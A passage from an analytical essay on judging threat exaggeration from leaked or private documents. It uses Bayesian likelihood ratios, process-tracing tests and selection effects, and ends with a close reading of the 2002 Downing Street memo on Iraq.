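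The scheme does not record how likely leaders say an attack is. A leader who says that an enemy will attack could therefore receive the same score as one who puts the chance at one in five.

The two studies of Kennedy reached different results. *The Public and Private Beliefs of Margaret Thatcher* (Kostoulas, 2019) reports that Jonathan Renshon compared Kennedy's official speeches from the summer of 1962 with transcripts of his private discussions from the same period and found the two profiles "remarkably similar." But *The Operational Code of John F. Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Marfleet, 2000) found evidence of "initial private belligerence" that October. Kostoulas cites Marfleet's study as finding no sign of impression management, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

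The findings are compatible if a president's general outlook is stable in ordinary months but his private and public words diverge at the start of a crisis. Kennedy and his advisers spent nearly a week discussing air strikes and other options before he told the country about the missiles, and by then he had settled on a naval blockade. Some of the difference may reflect a change of mind rather than deception. A president who is more belligerent in private than in public is not exaggerating a threat, and belligerence is a poor measure of how dangerous Kennedy thought the missiles were.

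Even Kennedy's private words may have been guarded. In *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Welch and Blight praise the candour of the recordings of his crisis meetings, because nearly everyone in the room was unaware of being recorded. But Kennedy knew, so the tapes are better evidence of his advisers' thinking than of his own.

In a student thesis at Leiden University, Kostoulas tested whether Margaret Thatcher hid her beliefs in public to meet expectations of a female leader. Kostoulas compared nine of her speeches with six private texts on sixteen measures. Only one difference was statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce in sixteen tests at the usual threshold. With so few texts, though, the test could easily have missed real differences. The private texts also include interviews, on the grounds that people speak spontaneously in them, but an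 interview for publication is hardly private.

The thesis also describes a contrast that the word counts did not detect. Thatcher sounded calm and resolute in public during the Falklands War of 1982, but in a private memoir the following year she wrote of "anguish" and "worry." If that account is accurate, she was more frightened than she let the public see. A wartime leader has good reasons to hide fear, and the head of any organisation might too if its staff or investors could panic.

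Preparation may explain some of the apparent difference between public and private speech. Schafer and Crichlow (2000), in *Bill Clinton's operational code*, compared President Clinton's prepared speeches with his spontaneous remarks and judged the spontaneous ones a better measure of his personal leanings. Most private talk is spontaneous, while most major public warnings are drafted in advance, so differences between them may come from the speechwriter, as George and Bennett warned. An unscripted public interview may therefore reveal more than a drafted confidential memo.

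### How the White House read Soviet messages

Katagiri and Min studied how the White House decided whether to trust Soviet officials' public or private statements between 1958 and 1963, when the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin. They assembled more than 18,000 American documents. These included State Department telegrams recording what Soviet officials said privately, a government monitoring service's translations of their public statements, and White House papers showing how American leaders interpreted both. They also searched newspaper reports for hostile Soviet and East German actions and counted 91, mostly the stopping or detention of military convoys.

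Researchers coded a sample of the documents by hand for signs that the Soviet Union was willing to use force over Berlin, and trained a statistical model to code the rest. Hostile actions influenced the White House more than statements did, and private statements influenced it more than public ones. Many theorists of international relations had expected public statements to have more influence than private ones, because backing down from a public threat harms the leader who made it.

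Katagiri and Min studied what the Americans believed and did not test whether Soviet officials meant what they said. A private threat to an opponent can be a bluff, and Khrushchev had good reason to want his taken seriously. So the study does not show that private statements are more sincere.

Public and private statements may differ for innocent reasons. Katagiri and Min argue that private messages were more persuasive because they were clearer. A public statement has to address allies, opponents and voters at once, so a government's public statements vary more and can seem to contradict each other. An official may emphasize different things to different audiences and still believe everything they say.

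### Lost nuance

Sincere people often drop their caveats in public, so a missing "probably" is weak evidence of deceit. Saddam's language fits this pattern, as he was more tentative in private even though he had no election to win. Of these studies, only Dyson and Raleigh's measured how definite the wording was, so the measured evidence comes from one dictator.

His language was only modestly more tentative in private, where about 66 of every 100 words the software tagged were tentative, compared with 62 in public. A speaker who follows that pattern drops some caveats in public but does not turn a one-in-five chance into a certainty. The need to be brief does not excuse the engineer either, because "the dam could fail" is shorter than "the dam will certainly fail."

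These researchers averaged thousands of words from a handful of heads of government to describe their general outlook. They didn't set out to check individual threat claims, and none of the leaders they studied was a scientist or the head of a company. A leader could lie about one weapon in one speech and barely change the averages, so these profiles can't replace matching individual claims.

The investigator can also ask what the private listener wanted to hear. If the engineer's colleague was campaigning for money to rebuild the dam, he would have wanted a higher number, so she had little reason to say "one in five" unless she believed it. If he was her manager and had just refused to pay for repairs, she may have picked a low number to please him. Her emails to other people would help show whether she believed the figure, especially if she gave the same one to someone who wanted a higher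 one.

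## How strongly does a contradictory document count?

Sincere people sometimes privately write things that seem to contradict their public claims, and people who deliberately exaggerate often leave no record of it. A contradictory document therefore counts against a speaker only to the extent that an exaggerator would have been more likely than a sincere person to write it. Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory, quantifies that comparison.

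### Bayes' rule

Suppose the county's director of public works says on television that the dam will fail in the next big storm. An investigator wants to know whether he was deliberately exaggerating or sincere. Before reading any of his messages, she puts the chance that he exaggerated at 20 percent. She can then update that figure with a short formula:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

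Odds are the chance of one possibility divided by the chance of the other. The prior odds are the odds before she sees the evidence, here 20 to 80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if he exaggerated divided by its probability if he was sincere. The posterior odds are the odds she should accept after seeing the evidence.

She reads a small random sample of his messages, and in one he tells a friend, "Between us, that dam isn't going anywhere." We assume that a sample of this size would contain a line of disbelief with probability 0.30 if he exaggerated and 0.03 if he was sincere. The first figure is low because people seldom write down that they are misleading the public. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 divided by 0.03, or 10, so the odds that he exaggerated rise from 0.25 to 2.5, a probability of about 71 percent. If she had found no such line, the ratio would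 have been 0.70 divided by 0.97, or 0.72, and her estimate would have fallen only from 20 percent to about 15 percent.

The chance that he was sincere is still 29 percent, because she initially thought sincerity four times as likely as exaggeration. The 0.03 is easy to mistake for that chance.

Now suppose that a political opponent searches the director's whole archive for the worst line and publishes the same sentence. An archive is far more likely than a small sample to contain something damaging, so the probabilities of finding such a line might be 0.95 if he exaggerated and 0.60 if he was sincere. The ratio is now only about 1.6, and the line raises the estimated probability that he exaggerated from 20 percent to about 28 percent. If a determined opponent finds nothing, the ratio is 0.05 divided by 0.40, and the estimate falls to about 3 percent. An investigator therefore needs to know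 how someone found a quotation as well as what it says, because the same sentence is weaker evidence when it comes from a search for the worst line.

The figure of 0.60 for a sincere man, which may look high, reflects the size of the archive. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) gives the relevant formula, for a researcher who has many results and reports only the most impressive. If each item has a probability α of looking damning by chance, the probability of finding at least one among N items is 1 − (1 − α)^N. If a sincere director writes one unfortunate line per thousand messages, the chance of finding one is 3 percent in a sample of 30 messages and 60 percent in an archive of 920, and with 10,000 messages it is practically certain. An opponent could find a damning line from almost anyone in an archive that large, so finding one would be almost no evidence of insincerity.

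### Van Evera's four tests

Political scientists often explain a single event by process tracing, checking rival explanations against detailed evidence from inside the case. In 1997 Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests for such evidence, each of which amounts to a claim about likelihood ratios. The table applies them to the director, starting from a prior probability of 20 percent. The hoop row uses the figures for the searched archive, and the smoking gun row those for the random sample.

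| Test | Chance of the evidence if he exaggerated | Chance if he was sincere | Estimate if it turns up | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.50 | 0.40 | 24% | 17% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 28% | 3% |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.03 | 71% | 15% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 92% | 1% |

An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does little to confirm it. A smoking-gun test can strongly support an explanation, but an explanation can easily fail it and still be true. BetterEvaluation, a website for people who assess public programmes, traces the name to a murder suspect found holding a recently fired gun. Most murderers are never found that way, so the lack of a gun hardly clears a suspect.

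The director's line is a smoking gun if it comes from the random sample, but only a hoop test if it comes from the searched archive. Someone who publishes the worst line from an archive as a smoking gun has confused the two tests. This mistake seems common. In a report published by EBA (2021), a Swedish body that evaluates foreign aid, the author recalls that workshop participants tended to mix up the same two tests.

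Doubly decisive evidence is rare, and may be especially rare in cases of exaggeration. An email telling the press officer to call the failure certain "whatever the engineers think" would be very strong evidence. But most exaggerators would never write one, so its absence would be only weak evidence that no one exaggerated.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the four categories because evidence varies by degree and the likelihood ratio already captures the degree. They prefer to measure the weight of evidence in decibels, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30, the level they suggest for decisive evidence. The director's line has a weight of 10 decibels if it comes from the random sample but only 2 if it comes from the searched archive, and people usually don't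 notice a 2-decibel change in loudness. Even the bottom row of the table, at about 17 decibels, is below their level for decisive evidence.

The scale makes it easy to add up evidence, but the total is right only if each item adds new information. Ten messages from one bad afternoon should count as closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. A second line of disbelief, unconnected with the first and equally strong, would raise the investigator's estimate from 71 to 96 percent. If the second line is a reply in the same email thread, she should have half expected it after reading the first, so its ratio might be only 1.5, which would raise her estimate to 79 percent.

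All these numbers are guesses, and the answer depends on them. Someone who began at 5 percent would reach 34 percent after seeing the line from the random sample, while someone who began at 50 percent would reach 91. If sincere people in that office wrote such things more freely, so that the 0.03 should be 0.10, the original investigator would reach 43 percent rather than 71. Fairfield and Charman admit that numbers may disguise vague judgments with "false precision," and their worked analysis of one case was longer than the original article, which covered four cases, including that one. They see more value in using the numbers to find out where two people disagree. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of their later book, reports a colleague's defence that researchers have to make these judgments anyway and that using the method at least makes them visible. That defence seems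 right for private records, because critics and defenders often argue about a quotation without noticing that they disagree about how often sincere people write such things.

### Who chose the documents?

The opponent's search produces a selection effect, a distortion that arises because someone chose which documents outsiders see. The Monty Hall puzzle shows how badly people can go wrong by ignoring such a choice. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. You pick door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is and always reveals a goat behind another door, opens door 3. Door 2 now has a two-thirds chance of hiding the car, though the two remaining doors seem equally likely. There was a two-thirds chance that the car was behind door 2 or 3, and the host had to avoid it. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) explains that Bayesian updating gives the right answer once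 the calculation includes the host's rule for choosing. It adds that the relevant probabilities aren't always clear, which is the usual difficulty with leaks because leakers seldom disclose how they chose what to release.

In *The Provenance Problem*, Darnton (2021) reviewed research that used leaked documents, including the roughly 250,000 American diplomatic cables that Chelsea Manning gave to WikiLeaks. Of 60 peer-reviewed articles that cited identifiable cables, half cited just one. Darnton accepts that a single document can be very valuable, but argues that readers need to know how the researcher found it. Only one of the 22 articles that cited three or more cables discussed their reliability at length.

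A leaker may also have chosen which papers scholars get to see. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, he held back the volumes on peace talks with North Vietnam. The same problem arose with the climate scientists' emails that hackers released in 2009 (Climategate), and it arises again in the dispute over which lines of OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman's diary are representative.

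A chosen document can still be informative. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows mathematically that the most extreme items from a large pool can be more or less informative to a decision-maker than the same number of random ones, depending on how the data are distributed. In the director's case, a damning line from a hostile search is weak evidence against him, but if the worst line his opponent can find is a complaint about the cost of sandbags, that is good evidence for him. Investigators can use this second kind of evidence only if they know that somebody searched hard and found nothing damning, and people rarely publish such results.

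Letting both sides search the files should help correct for selective evidence. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models a jury that wrongly treats the evidence it sees as a random sample. In the model, when both litigants produce evidence, the jury reaches the same decision it would have made with full information. Real litigants may have unequal budgets and unequal access to the files, so their selections may not cancel out. *Adversarial Selection* (2026) proposes a procedure in which one of two opposed parties first divides the items into groups, and proves that the resulting sample represents the whole better than a random one would. A court could in principle use a similar procedure to choose the emails that both sides must argue from. Without one, an investigator can at least ask how many messages someone searched and whether the other side could respond with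 messages of its own.

### Innocent explanations for a mismatch

The 0.03 in the example combines every way a sincere director might come to write such a line. Fairfield and Charman advise comparing a hypothesis with specific rivals instead of with its negation, because the same evidence can be strong against one rival and weak against another. Their example is Chile, where the right-wing opposition accepted the repeal of a tax subsidy for the rich in 2005. Government insiders said they had dropped the idea several times before because the right resisted it. Fairfield and Charman judge this testimony about 1,000 times more likely if the president's public appeal over inequality changed the right's mind than if Chile's cooperative institutions did, since those institutions had not changed. But they judge it only about twice as likely if the appeal changed the right's mind than if the right's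 wealthy supporters just had less at stake than before.

The director may have changed his mind between writing the message and appearing on television. An inspection report that reached him during that time would support this, especially if his messages grew steadily more worried after it. If he expressed similar disbelief in writing both before and after the broadcast, he would have had to change his mind twice, which is much less likely.

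He may have been talking about a **different claim**. If his friend had asked whether the county was going to demolish the dam, "that dam isn't going anywhere" meant that the county would leave it standing. The investigator needs to see the friend's message, which a published excerpt often leaves out.

**Jokes and venting** are harder to rule out, because people joke about things they believe as well as things they don't. Darnton cites Peter Galbraith, a retired diplomat, who explained that embassies put jokes and salacious details into cables to get busy officials in Washington to read them. The friend's reply may show how he took the remark. The director's other messages may show whether he is sarcastic about everything, even dangers he was spending money to prevent at the time. His actions on the dam are better evidence than his tone. If he quietly moved his staff out of the valley below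 it, the line was probably a joke.

In a planning meeting he may have played **devil's advocate**, arguing that the dam was safe in order to test the case for repairs. An agenda that gave him the role, or a colleague's notes describing it, would largely establish that he did. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the evidence as "source S stated X" in those circumstances, rather than as X itself. If his role was to argue that the dam was safe, he would have done so whatever he believed. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the investigator's estimate returns to about 20 percent.

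He may have been **quoting someone else**. Quotation marks can disappear when people paste text into an email, and an excerpt can cut off the sentence that introduced the quotation, as happened with the Exxon study, which was reporting a widely held theory. The investigator can search other people's earlier documents for the same wording. She should also check whether he agreed with the quotation, since people often forward an article because they agree with it.

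**Simplification for lay readers** would explain why he told his engineers "very likely" and the public "will," but not why he told a friend that the dam was safe. The best test is what he said when a reporter pressed him. A speaker who had only simplified would usually give the fuller version when asked, whereas an exaggerator has a reason to repeat the short one. If the press office cut the probability from a draft because "nobody will move for a maybe," that would count against him, though he might still have thought the danger serious enough to justify an evacuation.

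These explanations are compatible with each other and with exaggeration. *2019 Addendum To accompany David Collier's 2011 Process Tracing Article* (2019) notes that rival explanations sometimes coincide or include each other. The director might have become somewhat more worried after an inspection and then exaggerated how worried he was.

A defender can also invent an innocent explanation for almost any line, but an explanation that was improbable to begin with deserves little weight, even if it fits the words perfectly. People rarely argue against their own views in private messages, so the director would need evidence beyond his own word that he had been playing devil's advocate.

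### Missing records

Finding no private statement of disbelief lowers the estimate to 3 percent only if such a statement would probably have survived and been found. Governments classify documents, companies and officials delete them, lawyers withhold them, and careful people never write them. The effect on the calculation depends on why no such statement was found.

Gibbs (1995) compares three theories of why governments keep secrets. The first is that they are hiding things from foreign enemies. The second is that agencies classify papers out of habit or to gain an advantage over each other, which leaves fairly random gaps. Under either theory, most historians can work without too much difficulty. The third is that officials hide things from their own public. This would be much worse for researchers, because the most controversial papers would be the ones missing.

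Gibbs tested the theories on the Congo crisis of 1960–61. In September 1960 the American representative told the United Nations that nobody should be allowed to intervene unilaterally, while the Central Intelligence Agency was backing Joseph Mobutu's coup against the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba. Soviet newspapers soon reported that the Americans were paying Mobutu, so the secrecy hid little from Moscow. Much of the story came out only in 1975, under pressure from Congress, and early scholars who relied on public sources missed it. Gibbs also quotes a 1947 memo, declassified in 1994, in which the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to withhold papers on human experiments that "might have adverse effects on public opinion or result in legal suits." The memo allowed the release of research that might help to treat diseases.

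Gibbs calls his findings tentative, and the Congo is a selected case too, since he could study it only because so many of its secrets had come out. Habit must also explain much of the secrecy. According to an article published by the CIA, American officials made more than 10 million classification decisions in 1981. The National Security Archive, a private research group that campaigns for disclosure, has collected decisions it considers "highly questionable, sometimes silly." Obtaining files can also be slow. A historian writing for the History News Network received only some of the files requested, often with parts removed, and some came ten years later, after the book was out.

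Suppose that, in the worked example, a censor removes nine out of ten lines of disbelief before releasing the random sample, whether or not the director was sincere. The chance of finding one falls from 0.30 to 0.03 if the director was insincere, and from 0.03 to 0.003 if the director was sincere. The ratio is still 10, so a line that escapes the censor still raises the estimate to 71 percent. But finding nothing now leaves the estimate at almost exactly 20 percent instead of lowering it to 15. Censorship therefore makes finding nothing almost uninformative without weakening the damning documents that survive. Finding nothing is more informative after a hostile search, though any damning document the search turns up is weaker evidence.

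Interpreting deleted messages takes the same care. If an office routinely deletes every message after ninety days, the deletion is not evidence of what the director believed. If he deleted only the messages about the dam, the day after receiving a court order to produce them, he probably had something to hide. But that might be negligence or an embarrassing contract, so the deletion is stronger evidence of guilt in general than of exaggeration.

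During discovery, legal privilege usually lets a party withhold confidential messages in which it sought or received legal advice. Lawyers often review an organisation's public statements about danger, so the withheld messages may include some of its frankest discussions of what it could safely claim. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the other side can still ask the director under oath what he knew about the dam.

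People who expect disclosure may put nothing sensitive in writing. Gibbs cites former CIA officer John Stockwell, who reported that the agency kept no record of some highly sensitive operations and kept "soft" files on others outside its official system, beyond the reach of freedom-of-information requests. Darnton notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis raised a similar objection to studies of harsh interrogation that rely on CIA cables, on the grounds that much of the debate was spoken and never reached the files.

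Other people write private messages with future readers in mind. If the director expects a court to see his emails, he may tell colleagues he is frightened whether or not he means it, so such messages are weak evidence of sincerity. A written line of disbelief from the same period would be stronger evidence, because he would have known it could hurt him. But he would be more likely to express disbelief by telephone. Suppose this caution lowered the chance that an insincere director would leave such a line in writing from 0.95 to 0.60, the same as for a sincere one. Even a complete search of his archive would then leave the investigator's estimate at 20 percent, whether or not it found one.

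## What does the Downing Street memo prove?

On 23 July 2002, eight months before the invasion of Iraq, British prime minister Tony Blair met senior ministers and officials at 10 Downing Street to discuss American plans for war. Matthew Rycroft, one of Blair's private secretaries, wrote the minutes, which became known as the Downing Street memo after they leaked. According to the minutes, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, who had recently held talks in Washington, reported that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy." Many opponents of the war took this as proof that the American government had knowingly lied about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

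The minutes are good evidence that Washington was set on war by the summer of 2002 and that officials were looking for a way to justify it. Together with related papers, they also suggest that ministers sounded more certain in public than their intelligence warranted. They do little to support the more serious charge that officials did not believe Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

### How the minutes became public

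Rycroft addressed the minutes to David Manning, Blair's foreign policy adviser, and sent them only to people who had attended. The journalist Michael Smith published them in *The Sunday Times* on 1 May 2005, four days before a British general election. *The Real News in the Downing Street Memos*, Smith's article in the Los Angeles Times, describes two leaks. In the first, while Smith still supported the war, a friend gave him six documents about the weeks before Blair visited President Bush in Crawford, Texas, in April 2002. The second came from a different source during the election campaign, and contained the minutes and a briefing paper that Cabinet Office officials had prepared for the meeting. Smith thought the timing of the second leak was significant because the war had left Blair in trouble with voters.

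The leakers chose these papers, probably to hurt Blair. But they handed over whole documents rather than single lines, and the official Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, later went through the government's files. Its 2016 report summarised the minutes at length and quoted many unleaked papers, including several from the days just before and after the meeting. Outsiders can rarely check a leaked document this thoroughly.

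The written record still has large gaps. When Rycroft gave evidence to the Iraq Inquiry in September 2010, inquiry member Sir Roderic Lyne told him that there were minutes for "extremely few" internal meetings on Iraq in the year and a half before the war. Blair had also spoken to his foreign secretary, Jack Straw, by phone more than thirty times in one period, and officials could find a record of only one call. Rycroft estimated that on an average day he wrote five to ten formal records, on all subjects, and 50 to 100 emails. He did not know how thoroughly anyone had searched the emails. The July minutes are therefore an unusually full record of one conversation, and other conversations may have been different.

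### From Washington to the minutes

The sentence about fixed intelligence is at least third-hand. American officials talked to Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of the intelligence service MI6, who appears in the minutes as "C." Dearlove then described these conversations at the meeting in London, and Rycroft paraphrased his account in a short paragraph that does not name the Americans.

Slate's *Let's Go to the Memo*, written soon after the leak, assumed that Dearlove's main source was George Tenet, the CIA's director. Dearlove told the inquiry that he had also seen Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, her deputy Stephen Hadley, and Lewis "Scooter" Libby, chief of staff to Vice President Dick Cheney. He called his conversations with Libby "quite contentious and difficult." They might have led him to describe the whole administration less kindly than if he had seen only Tenet.

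The inquiry found that a report dated 22 July on Dearlove's talks with Rice supported part of the paragraph. Dearlove said he had been told that the "decision had already been taken – the question was only how and when." Blair's communications director, Alastair Campbell, also wrote in his diary that Dearlove felt the Americans had "pretty much made up their minds." Two people who heard Dearlove recorded his view that war was coming.

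The remark about intelligence is less secure. It is not in the part of the diary entry that the inquiry quotes, and Dearlove disputed Rycroft's wording and asked for an amendment. Rycroft checked his notes, consulted others who had been at the meeting and left the text unchanged. When the inquiry asked Dearlove about a handwritten note that the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had made during the meeting, he accepted that he might well have said "fitted." Dearlove very probably said something of the kind, but "fitted" sounds less like forgery than "fixed" does, so an accusation can't safely rest on the exact verb.

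### Three readings of "fixed around"

Slate distinguished "fixed around" from "fixed," taking the memo's phrase to mean that officials sifted and interpreted intelligence to strengthen the case for a policy rather than falsified it. The harshest reading is that the Americans were fabricating evidence, but nothing else in the minutes refers to invented evidence. If Dearlove had discovered that an ally was forging intelligence, he would presumably have told the prime minister which reports to distrust, and the others at the meeting would have responded. Rycroft recorded no such warning, and the conversation moved on to military options.

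On the mildest reading, officials were only going to use intelligence to support a policy they already had. Rycroft told the inquiry that he had understood Dearlove this way, to mean that intelligence would become part of the public justification for regime change, which was already known American policy. His opinion matters because he chose the words, although he gave it eight years later. This reading doesn't explain, though, why the sentence begins with "But." The previous sentence says that Bush wants to remove Saddam Hussein by force, "justified by the conjunction of terrorism and WMD," and someone merely describing a publicity plan would have no reason to follow that with an objection.

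The middle reading, that officials were selecting evidence to support a decision they had already made, fits best and is close to Dearlove's own explanation. He told the inquiry that he had been referring to attempts "to join up terrorism and Iraq," with which he "radically disagreed." Tenet wrote in his 2007 memoir that Dearlove had complained to him of being misquoted. By Tenet's account, Dearlove thought that people around Cheney were "playing fast and loose with the evidence" of a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, but had not meant that anyone was doctoring the intelligence itself.

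Both men gave these explanations after the leak had embarrassed them, and Tenet ran the agency that was accused. However, a document written before the leak supports their explanations. On 22 July, the day before the meeting, Manning drew Blair's attention to a report of Dearlove's talks and commented that British views on the links between Iraq, terrorism and the development of WMD differed from Rice's. He called those links "not proven at best." The Sunday Times also connected Dearlove's remark with American attempts to tie Saddam to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it did so five years before Dearlove made the same connection at the inquiry.

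John Prados and Christopher Ames, who compared British and American papers in a 2010 analysis for the National Security Archive, think Dearlove may instead have meant a public "white paper" on Iraq's weapons that the CIA was drafting that year. Paul Pillar, the intelligence officer who supervised it, later said its purpose was "to strengthen the case of going to war with the American public." A new draft appeared in July, but Pillar also told Prados and Ames that the paper was "lying fallow" for most of the months after May, so it seems a less likely subject than the argument with Libby.

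If Dearlove's explanation is right, the most famous sentence in the minutes was mainly about al-Qaeda. It would be evidence that the American government exaggerated Saddam's ties to terrorists, but little evidence of what anyone thought of his weapons. The minutes alone cannot settle whether he is right because, as the Christian Science Monitor's *What the 'Downing Street' memos show* pointed out in 2005, they contain no details of which intelligence he meant.

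People can also select evidence for a conclusion they believe. Slate compared the Bush administration to the prosecutors in a joke by the columnist Murray Kempton, who left a mobster's trial and remarked, "They're framing a guilty man in there." In this account, officials sincerely believed in the threat and were so sure Saddam had the weapons that they embellished whatever came close to proving it, deceiving others about the strength of the evidence.

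### Comparing the minutes with public statements

The table pairs the private papers with public statements on related subjects.

| Public statement | Private record | Time between | Same speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw, 5 March 2002: the threat from Iraq's weapons programmes "is growing once more" | Straw, 23 July: "the case was thin" | 20 weeks | Yes |
| Blair, 11 March 2002: the threat from Saddam and his weapons is "not in doubt at all" | Cabinet Office paper, 8 March: "our intelligence is poor" | 3 days | No |
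| Blair, 24 July 2002: "we have not yet got to the stage of military action" | Conclusion of the meeting, 23 July: assume that Britain will take part in any military action | 1 day | Probably |
| Bush, 16 October 2002: "I hope the use of force will not become necessary" | Dearlove, 23 July: Washington now sees military action as inevitable | 12 weeks | No |

#### Bush and the decision for war

Mark Danner argued in 2005, in *The Secret Way to War*, that Bush had "already definitively decided" on war at least three months before he told Americans that it would be a last resort. Other British visitors had formed a similar impression. Sir Kevin Tebbit, the top civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, went to Washington on 18 and 19 July and found the administration "increasingly united in the view that military action will be taken." The bombing of Iraq is also consistent with an early decision.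 At the July meeting, the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, said that the Americans had begun "spikes of activity" to put pressure on the regime. Smith cites British figures showing that allied aircraft dropped almost no bombs on southern Iraq in March and April 2002, about 10 tons a month from May to August, and 54.6 tons in September.

"Definitively" is still too strong. Tebbit also described an "air of unreality" because he had seen so little detailed planning. Rycroft's minutes record Hoon as saying that no decisions had been taken, but that January was the likeliest start date. Danner quotes the part about January but not the part about decisions. In September Bush took the matter to the United Nations despite Cheney's opposition. According to Blair's memoir, the head of the armed forces, Admiral Sir Michael Boyce, thought in July that the Americans had decided on war unless Saddam had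 a real change of heart. Boyce's view seems about right. Bush may have kept some hope of avoiding war, but he had moved much closer to it than his October speech suggested.

Even so, the best-supported mismatch in the memo concerns Bush's October statement about his intentions, not a claim about the danger from Iraq. A president who was terrified of Saddam's weapons could also have decided on war early and hidden the decision, so a false statement about his intentions would not show that he exaggerated the threat.

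#### The search for a justification

The British officials openly discussed how to make a war lawful and popular. Straw suggested an ultimatum demanding that Saddam readmit UN weapons inspectors, which he said would help with the legal justification for using force. Blair said it would "make a big difference politically and legally" if Saddam refused. According to Smith's account of the blunter briefing paper, Blair had agreed at Crawford to support military action for regime change, and Britain would first have to "create the conditions" that would make joining in lawful. Smith at first considered this paper more important than the minutes, and later called the fixing of intelligence "old news."

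Danner concludes that officials proposed inspections in order to make war possible. The Iraq Inquiry describes the ultimatum more charitably, as a way to reconcile the American goal of regime change with Britain's aim of disarming Iraq, "if possible by peaceful means." The minutes partly support both readings. John Scarlett, who chaired the committee that assesses intelligence for the prime minister, told the meeting that Saddam would let the inspectors back in if he believed the threat of force was real. So at least one person in the room thought the ultimatum might work.

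Like the speech-planning papers in Ackerman's study, these passages show what the officials wanted to achieve but not how dangerous they thought Saddam was.

#### Blair's commitment

Blair's statement to Parliament on 24 July is a closer match, because he made it the day after the meeting and the meeting's conclusions were probably his too. Rycroft was "pretty sure" that they were the prime minister's own summing-up, although he had not labelled them as such. The first conclusion was that officials should assume Britain would take part in any American action, but that they needed to know more about the American plans before taking "any firm decisions." Lord Wilson, then head of the civil service, told the inquiry that the meeting had not "decided on much," but that some of the language had made war sound closer than he had imagined.

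Blair's statement to Parliament was literally true, but it left out the assumption his officials were now working from. In Mearsheimer's terms, this is concealment rather than lying. Like Bush's statement, Blair's was about plans for war rather than Iraq's weapons.

#### Straw and the thin case

Only Straw's pair of statements has the same person discussing the threat both in private and in public. In March he wrote in *The Times* that the threat was growing. At the July meeting he said that Saddam was not threatening his neighbours and that his WMD capability was less than that of Libya, North Korea or Iran.

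The two statements don't quite conflict, since a small programme can grow and still be smaller than North Korea's. In Campbell's account of the meeting, Straw ranked Iraq last of the four and said it had no nuclear weapons but did have "some offensive WMD capability." Straw later wrote that he had been asking why Iraq deserved the most severe treatment. He believed Iraq had some weapons capability but thought the case for attacking it was thin.

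A letter from Straw's own department is more damaging to the claim in his article. On 22 March Peter Ricketts, the Foreign Office's political director, wrote to Straw that Iraq's programmes were "extremely worrying" but had not, as far as officials knew, been "stepped up." What had changed since the September attacks, he wrote, was "our tolerance of them." He added that "bringing public opinion to accept the imminence of a threat from Iraq" was still a problem. The letter came 17 days after the article, so it does not prove that Straw knew better when he wrote it. It does show that a senior official who was sincerely worried about Iraq saw no sign that the danger was growing but still wanted the public to think it imminent, which looks like threat inflation by Kaufmann's standard.

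#### Overstated certainty

Blair's claim of 11 March that the threat was "not in doubt at all" is the clearest case of excessive certainty. Three days earlier, the Cabinet Office's "Iraq: Options Paper" had cautioned that "our intelligence is poor" and said that Saddam had not succeeded in seriously threatening his neighbours. It also said that Iraq "continues to develop WMD," which shows that officials believed in the weapons programmes despite having little information about them.

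Blair did not write the paper, and may have been more confident than the people who did. But on 24 July, the day after the meeting, Manning, his closest adviser on foreign policy, wrote to him that Britain, and he suspected the Americans too, had "only a hazy idea" of how Saddam could retaliate. Boyce had been unable to say whether troops should expect to face chemical or biological weapons. Manning had therefore asked Scarlett to review the intelligence, including whether Saddam had chemical and biological agents at all.

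The National Security Archive's documents show how officials handled such doubts that autumn, when the government was preparing a public dossier on Iraq's weapons. Desmond Bowen, a Cabinet Office official, advised Scarlett to be "as firm and authoritative as you can be." He accepted that caveats could make the dossier look more authentic, but warned that "opponents of action" would add up the judgments on which the government lacked "absolute clarity." An official review in 2004 found it a "serious weakness" that the dossier did not make the limits of the intelligence clear enough. Prados and Ames think officials left the caveats out deliberately. Bowen's advice supports them, although he left the decision to Scarlett. His advice is also much more direct evidence of overstatement than the July minutes, in which nobody discusses how confident the government should sound about the weapons.

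### Did the officials believe in the weapons?

Slate used the leaked papers to argue that British officials did believe Iraq had WMD. At the July meeting, officials discussed what would happen if Saddam used WMD on the first day of the war. Manning said that Saddam could also use them on Kuwait, and Hoon added, "Or on Israel." Blair said that regime change and WMD were linked because "it was the regime that was producing the WMD." The briefing paper raises the concern that removing Saddam would not be enough to control the weapons, and the March options paper says that a new Iraqi government might want them too, as long as Iran and Israel had theirs. Officials who knew that the weapons did not exist would hardly have discussed in secret how Saddam might use them, so these passages strongly favour belief over outright disbelief.

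Planning for a chemical attack is much weaker evidence of certainty than of belief, because a careful general prepares for one even if he thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance of it. Manning's note of 24 July expressed both doubt and fear. He asked whether Saddam possessed chemical and biological agents, then called it "alarmingly complacent" to assume that Saddam would hold them back until the last resort. He wrote that once the Americans invaded, Saddam could be very strongly tempted to strike at Kuwait "with everything in his armoury". If Blair thought like his adviser, he believed in the danger but overstated how sure he was of it.

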